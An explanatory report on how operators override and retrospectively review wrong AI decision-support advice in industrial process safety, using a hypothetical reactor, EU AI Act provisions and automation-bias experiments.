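# Human override and retrospective review after AI decision-support errors in industrial safety

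## How AI advice enters industrial safety decisions, and how it goes wrong

A decision-support system is software that recommends a decision or an action and leaves the choice to a person. On an industrial site, it may suggest to a control-room operator that an alarm is spurious, give an engineer a date for the next inspection of a pressure vessel, or draft the list of hazards that a safety team will discuss. When the advice is wrong, someone has to override it in time by rejecting it and making their own decision instead. Afterwards, someone has to find out why the advice was wrong and carry out a retrospective review, in which they search for and reassess earlier decisions that the same fault may have affected without anyone questioning them at the time.

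Most of the ideas here predate current AI. They come from process safety, the branch of engineering that deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases, and from long experience with people working alongside automatic equipment.

### The layers around a hazardous process

In a hypothetical chemical reactor, an operator feeds a liquid into a vessel that holds a catalyst. The reaction gives off heat, and water running through a jacket around the vessel carries it away. If the reaction makes heat faster than the water removes it, the contents get hotter, the reaction speeds up and makes still more heat, and the pressure can climb until the vessel bursts. Engineers call this a thermal runaway.

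Several layers of protection keep a vessel from bursting. Ordinary control corrects most deviations through an automatic loop that opens the coolant valve a little when the temperature rises and closes it when the temperature falls. If the temperature still moves too far, an alarm sounds and an operator has some minutes to act. The next layer is the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves. It cuts the feed (a "trip") once the temperature crosses a set limit, whatever the control loop is doing. The final layer is physical relief, a valve or bursting disc that opens under pressure and needs no software.

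The layers are needed because any one of them will eventually fail. In *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, a review for Norway's offshore safety regulator, Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) find that many of the regulator's requirements rest on the same principle: no single failure or mistake may lead to unacceptable consequences, so independent barriers must be in place in case one occurs.

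An advisory AI takes readings from the control system and displays advice to the operator, but it does not control equipment itself. Software in a dedicated safety function must meet strict standards for development and verification, and Markussen and colleagues do not expect AI to be used there in the near future. They found few established standards for advisory and planning systems. AI is therefore arriving first where there are the fewest rules, alongside the safety layer that depends on human judgement.

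AI advice can do harm even when the trip and the relief valve are intact. A trip reacts only to what its sensors measure, and some dangerous states don't push any single temperature or pressure over its limit. Advice can also weaken protection layers it isn't connected to. Markussen and colleagues give the case of a site that cites an advisory application's continuous data analysis as a reason to test its equipment less often, so a dangerous fault stays hidden for longer. If the fault is in the trip itself, the operator is relying on protection that no longer works. Wrong advice may also come without any warning, for example when a rare operating condition was absent from the AI model's training.

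### Four ways to build the adviser

Written rules are the oldest approach. A specialist writes pairs of conditions and advice, and the software matches current readings against the conditions. One rule in the hypothetical reactor's system is "temperature rising fast and coolant flow normal: suspect a drifting sensor, continue feeding". The same readings always produce the same advice, and anyone can read the rule, but the software doesn't consider conditions that nobody wrote down.

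A probabilistic model assigns a probability to each possible cause and updates it as readings come in. Instead of "suspect a drifting sensor", it would print something like "sensor drift 95%, real heat 5%". The probabilities come from expert estimates or counts of past events, so they reflect the plant as it was when those estimates or counts were made.

Learned predictors need no stated rules because an algorithm fits a pattern to past data, such as the vibration of pumps that later failed, and applies it to new data. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies warn in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that such models can lose accuracy when they receive data unlike their training data, and that changes to a production process can affect their performance. This is usually called model drift, although the name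 is slightly misleading when only the plant has changed.

Language models that retrieve documents are the newest of the four. The software searches a store of procedures, manuals and past reports, then passes what it finds to a language model, which writes an answer. The answer can be wrong because the store holds an outdated procedure, the search picks the wrong passage, or the model generates false information. CISA also notes that engineers usually build randomness into these models, so the same question can produce different answers. This makes it harder to find out later why the system gave particular advice.

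Real products often combine these approaches, for instance by putting a language model in front of a learned predictor so the operator reads a sentence instead of a score.

### A change of catalyst

The reactor's rule made sense for the original catalyst. The reaction could not heat the vessel quickly while coolant was flowing normally, so a fast rise on the display most likely meant a faulty temperature sensor. In March, the hypothetical site adopts a more active catalyst, but nobody changes the rule. The reaction can now produce heat faster than a normal flow of coolant removes it, so the same readings may indicate the start of a runaway reaction. In November, the temperature climbs fast while coolant flow is normal. The system recommends that the operator continue feeding the reactor, but the operator stops the feed.

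Some invented numbers illustrate how the new catalyst affected the advice. Suppose that with the old catalyst the site logged 100 fast rises with normal coolant flow, of which 95 were sensor faults and 5 were real. Suppose also that the new catalyst makes real rises ten times as frequent over the same running time but doesn't change the number of sensor faults. The site would then log 95 sensor faults and 50 real rises, so the chance that any given rise is a sensor fault would drop from 95% to 95/145, or about 66%. A probabilistic model that still used the old counts would continue to report 95%. The written rule gives no probability, so the operator has even less basis for questioning it.

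Investigators would call the catalyst's effect a knowledge gap, meaning information that correct advice required but the system's rules and facts didn't include. The gap existed for eight months before anyone did anything about it.

### Fast advice, slow advice and four kinds of error

The operator had minutes to accept or reject the November advice, and the plant's behavior would soon have shown whether the advice was right. An operator can override fast advice like this immediately, provided they notice that something is wrong.

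Slow advice takes effect over months or years. A system may recommend that a vessel go four years between inspections instead of two, or it may help a team with a hazard and operability study, in which engineers go through a plant line by line and ask what happens if a flow, temperature or pressure departs from its intended value. No display shows that an inspection interval is too long. If the metal is thinning, the first evidence may come from the next inspection or a leak. By then the people who accepted the advice may have changed jobs, and other decisions will depend on it.

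Fast or slow, advice can be wrong in four ways. The examples in the table are invented.

| Error | What happens | In fast advice | In slow advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The advice reports a danger that is not there | An operator shuts down a healthy reactor | Engineers open a sound vessel for an inspection it did not need |
| Missed hazard | A danger exists and the advice is silent or reassuring | A tank overfills with no warning | A hazard study leaves out a runaway reaction |
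| Wrong diagnosis | The advice picks up a real change and names the wrong cause | A real rise in heat passes for a sensor fault | Wear from sand in a pipe goes down as corrosion |
| Wrong action | The recommended step is unsuitable, whatever the diagnosis | The operator keeps feeding a reactor with no trustworthy thermometer | A site tests a shutdown valve less often than it should |

CISA warns that false alarms cause unnecessary downtime, add to operators' mental load, distract them and may lead to further human error. When the system misses a hazard, operators who rely on it may overlook critical safety information because the system did. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it omits, despite contrary evidence.

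In the hypothetical reactor, a wrong diagnosis led to a wrong action, but the action would have been doubtful even if the diagnosis had been right. If the thermometer really is drifting, the operator has lost a very important reading, and adding more reactant is a strange response to that. An investigator who corrected only the diagnosis would leave in place the part of the rule that calls for more reactant when the thermometer drifts.

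### What is in use

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has tried to find out how the industries it regulates use AI. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) combined examples from HSE staff with an anonymous survey that ran from August to November 2024, mostly through LinkedIn. Removing 47 invalid entries left 247 uses of AI in 14 sectors.

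Health and safety management was the largest defined group, at 25.9% of uses, followed by control of plant or equipment at 21.0% and monitoring of workers and workplaces at 16.2%. Maintenance systems accounted for only 3.6%. These percentages are only rough, because a third of the entries were classed as "Other" and the language-processing model that sorted them was right about 84% of the time on a sample of 100. The finer classification gives a clearer result, with the automatic writing of health and safety documents, such as risk assessments and method statements, making up a quarter of all uses.

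Much of the AI in the survey therefore gives slow advice, often in a form that does not look like advice, such as a draft risk assessment for somebody to check. One respondent reported using GPT-4 to write safety documents with over 90% accuracy. Managers reviewed the output, the company kept the tool away from high-risk operations, and the entry listed no assurance method. Others used generative AI to help with hazard and operability studies and to help calculate where explosive atmospheres may form. The survey also found faster uses, such as setting fill-level limits in process plants as conditions change, monitoring for overpressure, and alerting workers when they should not operate a pipeline under maintenance.

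Rule-based expert systems barely appear in the survey, and only in a small part of drone inspection, perhaps because few people now describe a set of written rules as AI. The hypothetical reactor's system is old-fashioned by this measure, but a learned predictor trained before March, or a language model using last year's operating manual, would have the same fault.

The survey is limited because its respondents were self-selected and described their own systems, and Chambers and colleagues do not present them as a representative sample. It is also two years old, and the products have changed since. In April 2026 Honeywell, a large maker of plant control systems, released an assistant for control-room operators that combines a plant's historical data with live readings and uses language models to warn of upcoming problems (Automation World, *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology*,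 2026). Four months earlier, CISA had described language models as typically found in the business networks above the plant, and simpler predictive models in the layers that run it.

Chevron and TotalEnergies piloted the Honeywell assistant before its release. Honeywell says that in the pilots it predicted alarm incidents an average of five to ten minutes before they would normally have occurred. No independent check supports that figure, and Automation World gives no rate of false or missed predictions. Five minutes of warning is very useful if nearly every warning is real, but operators will learn to ignore the warnings if most are false.

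### The record of accidents

None of this work gives a count of industrial accidents caused by wrong AI advice. Chambers and colleagues asked about uses, challenges and potential risks, but not about accidents that AI had caused, and they report none. Their respondents worried about over-reliance, systems that fail to recognise a hazard, and opaque models that complicate accident investigation. The examples of risk in Markussen and colleagues are also things that could happen offshore, not accidents that did. In *The AI Safety Paradox*, Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) reviewed 333 sources on the safe adoption of AI in engineered systems, but the two case studies in their infrastructure chapter are autonomous vehicles and financial services, which are less useful here than a process plant would have been.

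Because the record is poor, a lack of reported cases is weak evidence of safety. An accident that follows bad advice can easily be recorded as operator error or instrument failure, particularly if nobody kept a copy of the advice. When advice causes harm slowly, years may pass before anything breaks. HSE plans to consult in 2026/27 on changes to the regulations under which employers report injuries and dangerous occurrences. Its outline mentions digital reporting but not recording whether AI played a part. Until somebody collects such cases, accidents with conventional automation are the nearest substitute. They can show how people respond to misleading output from a machine, but not how often AI produces it.

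### What European law counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties, including human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*, an industrial system can qualify if it is a product covered by certain EU product-safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must be assessed by an outside body before sale. A stand-alone system can qualify as a safety component of critical infrastructure, which McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* lists as digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants are not on that list, so the classification of the hypothetical reactor's advisory software would depend on whether a supplier sells it as part of a regulated product.

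The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 amendment, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that systems in service before those dates come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. An advisory system that a site installs next year could therefore stay exempt until someone significantly redesigns it.

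The amendment removes machinery from the products directly subject to the high-risk rules and requires the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking fails to detect a colleague, where the driver has no record to establish whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

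For advisory tools, the dispute is over what counts as a "safety component". The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 include any system that its maker intends to perform a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports the example of software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Even if its maker describes it purely in terms of efficiency, the software qualifies because a failure could produce carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion.

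A supplier of advisory software can reply that the tool only assists and a person decides, with a trip as backup. The July amendment supports this reply a little because, according to the European Parliament, functions that merely assist users or optimise performance no longer fall automatically under the high-risk duties. But the exemption applies only where a failure poses no risk to health or safety, so the question remains whether a failure of the tool would pose such a risk. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement also has no effect on whether a system is high-risk under the draft guidelines.

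It is unclear whether a failure "endangers" anyone when it can cause harm only through an operator's decision. The combustion software acts directly on the burner, while the reactor's advice has no effect until somebody follows it, although the site installed the system for that purpose. In this hypothetical case, a supplier could also argue that a rule somebody typed in by hand falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system, which requires the system to infer from its input how to generate its output. The guidelines cannot settle these questions. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

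## What an override is and how an operator takes control

To override a system, a person must reject its recommendation or action and substitute their own. Doubting the advice is not enough. The operator of the hypothetical reactor overrode the advisory system in November by stopping the feed.

Control room operators use the word more loosely, often calling the switch that disables an automatic trip an "override", although it bypasses a protective function. Elliott's *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?* lists inhibits, suppressions, forcing, impairments and bridging as other names for a bypass. The confusion matters because a bypass removes some of a plant's protection, while overriding advice leaves it in place.

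### What does not count as an override

An operator who reads "continue feeding", doubts it and does nothing has declined the advice without overriding it, because the feed keeps running just as it would have if the operator had agreed. If the advice had been to stop feeding, an operator who decided to continue would have overridden it without touching anything. An operator who never read the advice made no decision about it.

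Switching to manual control changes who moves a valve. An operator can switch to manual and still do what the AI recommended, or reject the advice while every control loop stays in automatic, for instance by setting a lower target temperature for the cooling loop.

An emergency shutdown closes feeds and moves other equipment in a set sequence until the plant is in a safe state. A person can override the decision-support tool by starting a shutdown against the tool's advice, though this is only one way to do so. A shutdown is not an override if the safety instrumented system trips the reactor automatically, or if an operator presses the shutdown button because the tool recommended it.

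An operator can also bypass a protection by following bad advice. Suppose the operator of the hypothetical reactor had believed the tool's diagnosis of a drifting sensor and disabled the high-temperature trip to avoid a needless stop. They would have accepted the tool's advice and removed the trip that would protect the reactor if that advice was wrong.

### Delays, half-measures and a muted tool

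Suppose the tool recommends stopping the feed and the operator lets it run for four more minutes. The delay is an override while it lasts if the operator chose to wait, for example to check a second thermometer, but not if they were busy with another alarm. The reactor receives the same extra feed either way. The November advice was to continue, so an operator who spent four minutes checking it before stopping the feed would have followed the advice for those four minutes, whatever they were thinking.

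Partial compliance is easier to judge if the diagnosis and the recommended action are considered separately. An operator who agrees that the thermometer is drifting but refuses to feed a reactor whose temperature they can't measure overrides only the action. An operator who halves the feed when the tool recommends the full rate overrides the recommended rate. An operator who rejects the diagnosis but keeps feeding for another reason has followed the recommendation, though the disagreement is worth recording because it may be the first sign of a faulty rule.

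Muting the tool is harder to classify, because the operator has not rejected any particular advice but will not see what the tool advises next. Whether this is a bypass depends on what the site relies on the tool for. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* describes protective functions that consist of a sensor, an alarm, an operator's response and the equipment the operator then moves. If a site claims that such a function cuts the risk of a major accident by more than a factor of ten, HSE classes the whole chain, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system. Muting the tool is a bypass if its warnings are part of such a chain, but not if the site claims no protection from them.

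### How much evidence an override needs

The evidence an operator needs depends on the direction of the override. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, T the cost of a needless stop and H the cost of continuing into a real hazard. On average:

- stopping costs (1 − p) × T
- continuing costs p × H

Stopping is cheaper when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × T, which rearranges to p > T/(T + H). With T at £200,000 and H at £50 million, the threshold is 0.2/50.2, or about 0.4%. The operator should stop if the chance that the hazard is real is more than about 1 in 250.

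An operator can therefore stop without proving the tool wrong, but must be at least 99.6% sure that there is no hazard before continuing against a stop recommendation. Suppose only one in 20 of the tool's stop recommendations is right, so the chance of a hazard starts at 5%. A normal reading from a second thermometer brings that chance below 0.4% only if the thermometer misses fewer than about one in 13 real temperature rises, even if it never gives a false alarm. One normal reading may therefore not be enough to justify continuing, though most operators would find it very reassuring.

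By this test, the hypothetical reactor's rule was wrong before anybody changed the catalyst. With the old catalyst, 5% of fast rises were real, which is more than ten times the threshold, but the rule recommended feeding.

The rule's author might reply that the trip would have cut the feed anyway. Suppose the trip works 99 times in 100 and costs the same £200,000 as a manual stop. Continuing into a real rise then costs £698,000 on average (0.99 × £200,000 + 0.01 × £50 million), which raises the threshold to about 22%. On these figures the rule was defensible with the old catalyst, when 5% of rises were real, but wrong with the new one, when 34% were.

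But relying on the trip in this way uses up a layer of protection that the site installed for operator errors. The invented log for the new catalyst had 50 real rises. If operators continued through all of them, a trip that fails once in 100 times would fail about once in every two periods like the one logged, leaving only the relief valve. Few sites would accept that, whatever the average cost.

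The formula also leaves out the hazards of a shutdown. Liquid already in the vessel keeps reacting, neighbouring units lose their supply, and someone has to restart the plant. If the average accident cost of a stop is S, the threshold becomes (T + S)/(T + H). A 1% chance of a £50 million accident during restart makes S £500,000 and raises the threshold from 0.4% to 1.4%. That is still low, but on some plants a sudden stop is much more dangerous than this.

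The formula's other omissions are harder to fix. It puts a value in pounds on deaths, and it treats p as known when the operator has at best a rough impression. It also allows only two choices. Pausing the feed for ten minutes might cost £5,000 instead of £200,000, and an operator with that option can act on even weaker evidence.

### Taking over, step by step

In a takeover, the operator notices the conflict, holds the process or moves it to a safe state, and takes manual control where necessary. The operator then checks independent instruments, isolates the AI tool, tells the others on shift, records the reason and hands over. The operator makes the plant safe before finding out whether the tool was right, because even a small doubt justifies a stop.

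The AI's advice may conflict with another reading, an unusual sound, or the operator's memory of an earlier change. People often miss such conflicts, and an override can't begin until someone notices one.

The safe state depends on the process. For the hypothetical reactor, it is feed off and coolant on, because the liquid already in the vessel will keep releasing heat. An operator who shut off everything, including the coolant, would make matters worse. The site has to determine the safe state beforehand and write it down, because nobody should have to work it out while the temperature is rising.

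An AI that only gives advice does not operate the equipment, so the operator may have no control to take back. Operators need to take control when they no longer trust the automatic control loop, or when the AI itself acts on the plant. Ford (2026), in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, describes a pilot at a plant of the petrochemicals company Borouge, where an AI agent corrected abnormal situations with minimal operator oversight. Ford works for Honeywell, whose technology the pilot used. CISA urges caution with systems that directly influence control, since a problem can escalate before operators know about it.

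Switching to manual can itself upset the process. A controller sends the coolant valve a number from 0 to 100%, where 100% is fully open. In automatic, the controller calculates this number, and in manual, the operator sets it. Suppose the temperature is rising and the controller is holding the valve at 65%, but the manual setting is still at 20% from last month. Without a safeguard, switching to manual would drop the valve to 20%. Bumpless transfer prevents this by making the manual setting continuously copy the controller's output while in automatic. The valve then stays at 65% after the switch until the operator adjusts it.

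Returning to automatic needs similar care. A typical controller adds two terms, one for the present error (the gap between the measured and target temperatures) and one that accumulates past errors. If the accumulated term kept growing while the operator was in charge, the valve would jump when automatic control resumed. The software therefore keeps adjusting that term so the sum matches the manual output. With the valve at 65% and the present error contributing 10 points, it sets the accumulated term to 55.

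A smooth transfer can also preserve a bad valve position. If the thermometer has been reading too low, the control loop has been closing the coolant valve, and the operator takes over with the valve nearly shut.

The operator next checks independent instruments. CISA recommends training operators to check AI output against other sensors, including vibration and temperature readings, and against their own senses. This check helps only if the second instrument doesn't share the suspected fault. In the hypothetical reactor, the cooling water provides a good check because a faulty thermometer in the vessel cannot warm it. At a flow of 10 kilograms a second, water that leaves the jacket 5°C warmer than it entered carries away about 210 kilowatts. If it leaves 8°C warmer at the same flow, it is carrying away more heat, about 335 kilowatts, regardless of what the vessel thermometer shows.

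The operator or a control engineer isolates the AI tool by taking its advice off the screens and cutting any route by which it can change the controls. They need to know beforehand what else depends on the tool, and CISA recommends keeping an inventory of AI components and the components that rely on them. If the same software sorts alarms, operators will get the whole unsorted list back at a bad moment. Whoever isolates the tool should keep its logs, inputs and the version of its rules, since investigators will need them.

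The operator tells the other people on shift about the override, because they may be reading the same advice about another reactor and a technician may be on the way to replace a thermometer that works. The operator then records the time, the advice, the readings, the action and the reason. A short reason is enough, such as "Cooling water too warm for a sensor fault". Reviewers can later use these notes to look for earlier decisions made under the same fault.

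At handover, the next shift needs to know that the tool is off, which loops are in manual mode, what to watch instead and who may turn the tool back on. Otherwise a colleague may assume that a loop is correcting the temperature when neither the loop nor an operator is doing so.

### The time available and the time needed

This sequence is useful only if the operator can complete it in time to prevent an accident. Engineers use the term "process safety time" for the interval between the start of a dangerous deviation and the accident it would cause if nobody intervened. The operator has only part of that time, because the deviation must first appear on a display and any action takes time to work.

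In the hypothetical reactor, the old catalyst allowed 20 minutes between the first visible sign and the trip limit, and the new one allows 8. The table gives invented times, in minutes, for two ways of responding.

| Step | Check first | Stop first |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the conflict | 2 | 2 |
| Check other instruments | 4 | After the stop |
| Decide and stop the feed | 1 | 1 |
| Reaction slows down | 3 | 3 |
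| Total before the rise ends | 10 | 6 |

The operator had time to check before stopping when the plant used the old catalyst. With the new one, checking first takes two minutes too long, while stopping first leaves two minutes to spare. The change of catalyst made the advice wrong and also shortened the time for rejecting it, so a site would need to update both the rule and the response procedure.

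Ed Marszal heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and has contributed to the American committee on safety instrumented systems since 1994. He asks whether a person can reasonably be expected to act within the process safety time. If not, the site needs an automatic function. HSE's guidance on alarm functions gives no response times and leaves assessing the operator's reliability to specialists.

An advisory tool can slow an operator's response to an alarm without anyone noticing. A site may have timed its operators years ago, when they heard an alarm and cut the feed. Now they also read a message that the alarm is probably spurious, and weigh it against the alarm before acting. This adds a minute to a protective function that the site may still be relying on to reduce risk tenfold.

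### Planning for the plant to run without the tool

An override applies to one piece of advice. If the same fault may affect other advice, the site has to withdraw the tool and switch to its fallback, a simpler mode of operation without AI. In its December 2025 guidance, CISA asks operators of critical infrastructure to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs no longer meet performance and safety requirements. It also asks for failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. Existing safety and incident-response procedures should cover the new ways the AI can fail and explain how to bypass or replace it.

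CISA recommends that the contract with the supplier specify when a site can disable AI features, with the operator in control of that choice. Suppliers should also tell customers about any indication that the AI can give improper advice. The guidance is voluntary and sets no numerical thresholds, so each site has to choose its own.

A rule for withdrawing the tool can be statistically sound and still act too late. Suppose the hypothetical site withdraws its tool whenever fewer than 17 of the last 20 "sensor fault" diagnoses prove right. A tool that is right 95% of the time would fail this test only about 2% of the time, so needless withdrawals would be rare. A tool that is right only 66% of the time, as after the change of catalyst, would fail it about 95% of the time. But by the time 20 cases have come in, the tool will have advised operators to keep feeding during about seven real rises.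 The test also works only if somebody finds out afterwards which rises were real. A rule that suspends the advice whenever the site changes a catalyst or raw material would have suspended it in March, before any of those rises.

The fallback also needs checking, because it can contain the same fault. If an operator of the hypothetical reactor turned off the software and opened a printed procedure from before March, they might find the same instruction to keep feeding. If one operator can watch four reactors only with the tool's help, the site should also decide in advance whether to add a second operator or run fewer reactors when the tool is withdrawn.

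### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act will make some of this compulsory for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias, particularly where the system makes recommendations. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

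That last requirement suits a machine better than advisory software. Stopping the hypothetical reactor's advisory software leaves the feed valve open, so the reactor is as dangerous as before. Article 14 also sets no response time, so a system could have a working override but give its advice too late for anyone to use the override.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. It must also keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. In the hypothetical reactor the fault lasted eight months, so a site that kept logs only for the minimum period would have lost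 the first two months of logs.

Many advisory tools may escape these duties. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* includes AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown, which goes well beyond advice. For electricity grids, the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* treats a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions on shutdown procedures. It excludes a system that warns a control centre of an impending outage, because the warning only adds to the operator's options. If the final guidelines keep that exclusion, the article that protects a person's ability to reject an AI tool's advice could fail to cover tools that rely on that ability as their main safeguard.

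### Stricter rules for bypasses

Process safety has had detailed rules for bypasses for much longer. As Elliott quotes IEC 61511, the main international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, a plant may keep running with a safety device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough. Operators must know how long the bypass may last and what to do before it starts, while it is in place, and before they remove it. The plant must protect the means of bypassing with keys or passwords.

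The time limit on a bypass comes from the calculation that justified the safety system. Marszal traces the common allowance of 72 hours to a device that fails on a Friday evening and is not repaired until Monday's day shift. Seventy-two hours is about 0.8% of a year, so if a trip is meant to fail only once in 100 demands, one such bypass a year raises its average chance of being unavailable from 1% to 1.8%.

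Marszal recommends handling each bypass as a temporary change under management of change, the formal check that a site makes before altering a plant or procedure. This requires a risk analysis, approvals, an end date and measures to compensate for the missing protection. If no other device can provide that protection, a person does, with instructions on which measurement to watch, at what value to act and what to do. Elliott and Marszal both work for companies that sell software for managing bypasses, but the requirements they describe are in the standard. If the site has an AI tool, it also makes sense that a person standing in for a high-temperature trip shouldn't rely on the tool if it uses the same thermometer as the trip.

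A site could use much of this procedure, including the end date and the compensating measures, to withdraw an AI tool. It shouldn't apply any of it to an operator who wants to stop the feed, because stopping has to be possible within a minute. Forms and approvals are justified when an operator wants to disable a trip and continue past a warning, because operators have caused serious accidents that way.

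### Authority to stop, and practice

Because of the same asymmetry, any operator on the unit should be able to stop the feed on their own judgement, while restarting, or continuing against advice to stop, should need a second person's agreement. The authority to stop has to be in the written procedures, or a new operator will phone a supervisor first and lose several of the eight minutes. Ford, who wants AI to have more authority over plants, also calls for explicit rules on when people take precedence over it.

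An operator's authority to stop a process has little effect if using it damages their career. Under the 0.4% threshold, an operator is right to stop when the chance of a real hazard is 1%, but 99 in 100 such stops will look needless afterwards. A manager who judges stops by their outcomes will therefore punish nearly all the correct ones, and operators will learn to wait for proof of a hazard before stopping.

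The EU's 1989 framework directive on health and safety at work gives operators some protection. It requires employers to let workers act against serious and imminent danger when they cannot reach their superior. Employers may not put workers at a disadvantage for doing so unless the workers acted carelessly or negligently. But a court may not see a 1% chance of a runaway as imminent danger, and it is hard to prove that a missed promotion was a reprisal. A site's own policy has to go further, for example by protecting every stop made in good faith and not counting needless stops in bonuses or appraisals.

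This can be expensive. The hypothetical site logged 95 sensor faults, and a full stop for each would cost £19 million. That cost is a strong reason to install a better thermometer or find a cheap way to pause the feed, rather than teach operators to ignore fast rises in temperature.

Operators also need to stay practised at running the plant manually. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It recommends training and clear operating procedures but doesn't say how often to practise. In a useful drill for the hypothetical reactor, the trainer would introduce wrong advice on a simulator without warning and time the crew from the first sign of trouble to a stable temperature. A drill in which the trainer announces that the tool has failed is easier, because the crew doesn't have to detect the problem. Sites need that drill too, preferably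 for a whole shift, since some operators may never have run the unit without the tool. If the crew takes eleven minutes and the process allows only eight, the site can lower the feed rate or set the trip to act sooner. Until it does, it shouldn't count the operator as a layer of protection.

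## Whether operators notice that the advice is wrong

The operator of the hypothetical reactor stopped the feed in November because the cooling water was warmer than a sensor fault could explain. Many people would have missed that clue, even with the reading in front of them. The most detailed evidence comes from laboratory experiments published between 2008 and 2015, in which volunteers ran simulated plants with a diagnostic aid. In the Berlin experiments, the aid's right and wrong answers were fixed in advance, so the aid was more like the reactor's written rules than a modern language model.

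### Following wrong advice and missing what the tool missed

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An operator who follows a wrong recommendation makes an error of commission, such as feeding a reactor that is running away. An operator who overlooks a problem because the tool didn't report it makes an error of omission, such as letting a tank overfill while the alarm list stays empty.

Complacency means checking an automatic system less than its reliability warrants. It can cause either error, but it can also go on for years without harm if the system happens to be right. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, complacency arises when people's manual tasks compete with the automated task for their attention. Some reduction in checking is sensible, since an operator who repeats all of a tool's work gains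 little from having it.

### A life-support plant with a faulty adviser

Manzey's group in Berlin used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system keeps oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits until something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor. The participant then has to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the minute the repair takes. Meanwhile, they have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

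When a fault occurs, the aid names a cause. Participants can check this against tank levels, flows and graphs, but each reading stays hidden until they click on it and disappears after ten seconds. Few control rooms hide readings this way, but it gave the researchers a record of every reading each person opened, which they could compare with the readings a full check required.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which engineering students used a diagnostic aid. The researchers told all 24 students that the aid could fail and that they should check it, and later excluded one student for not following the instructions. In the 100-minute test, the aid diagnosed eleven faults correctly, missed two and misdiagnosed the last. Seventeen of the remaining 23 students (74%) ordered the wrong repair.

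About four-fifths of those 17 had checked the diagnosis incompletely or not at all. Over the first nine faults, when the aid was still right, students who later caught the false diagnosis opened 89% of the relevant readings on average, while those who later followed it opened 49%. But about a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had opened every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong.

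Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found more people like this. Their first experiment divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group had no aid. The second group's aid only diagnosed faults, the third's also listed the actions to take, and the fourth's carried out those actions once the student approved. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a false one.

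Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid followed its wrong advice. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the fault correctly, so it wasn't especially hard. Eleven of the 18 who followed the aid had opened all the necessary readings first. How much the aid did made no clear difference. Six students followed the version that only diagnosed, seven followed the version that listed actions, and five followed the version that carried them out.

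Students who caught the false diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who followed it kept to their usual pace. This suggests that the students who followed it went through the check without taking in what it showed. It doesn't prove that looking longer helps, since the students who slowed down may have done so because they had already noticed a contradiction.

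### Looking without seeing

The second experiment tested this idea directly. Manzey and colleagues gave 88 students the most automated version of the aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, which was false, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown.

Eleven students followed the false diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the screen had shown a much lower flow. Only one student knew that the data contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he couldn't clearly explain why. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

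A questionnaire can't fully distinguish failing to see a number from misremembering it a few seconds later. Either way, the students had opened the right reading but got the fact wrong. *Misuse of automation*, published by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey in 2010, appears to describe the same experiment, with the same number of students and the same results, so the experiment should count only once.

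| Experiment | Faced a false diagnosis | Followed it | Had opened all the necessary readings first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 17 (74%) | About a fifth of the 17 |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 18 (43%) | 11 of the 18 |
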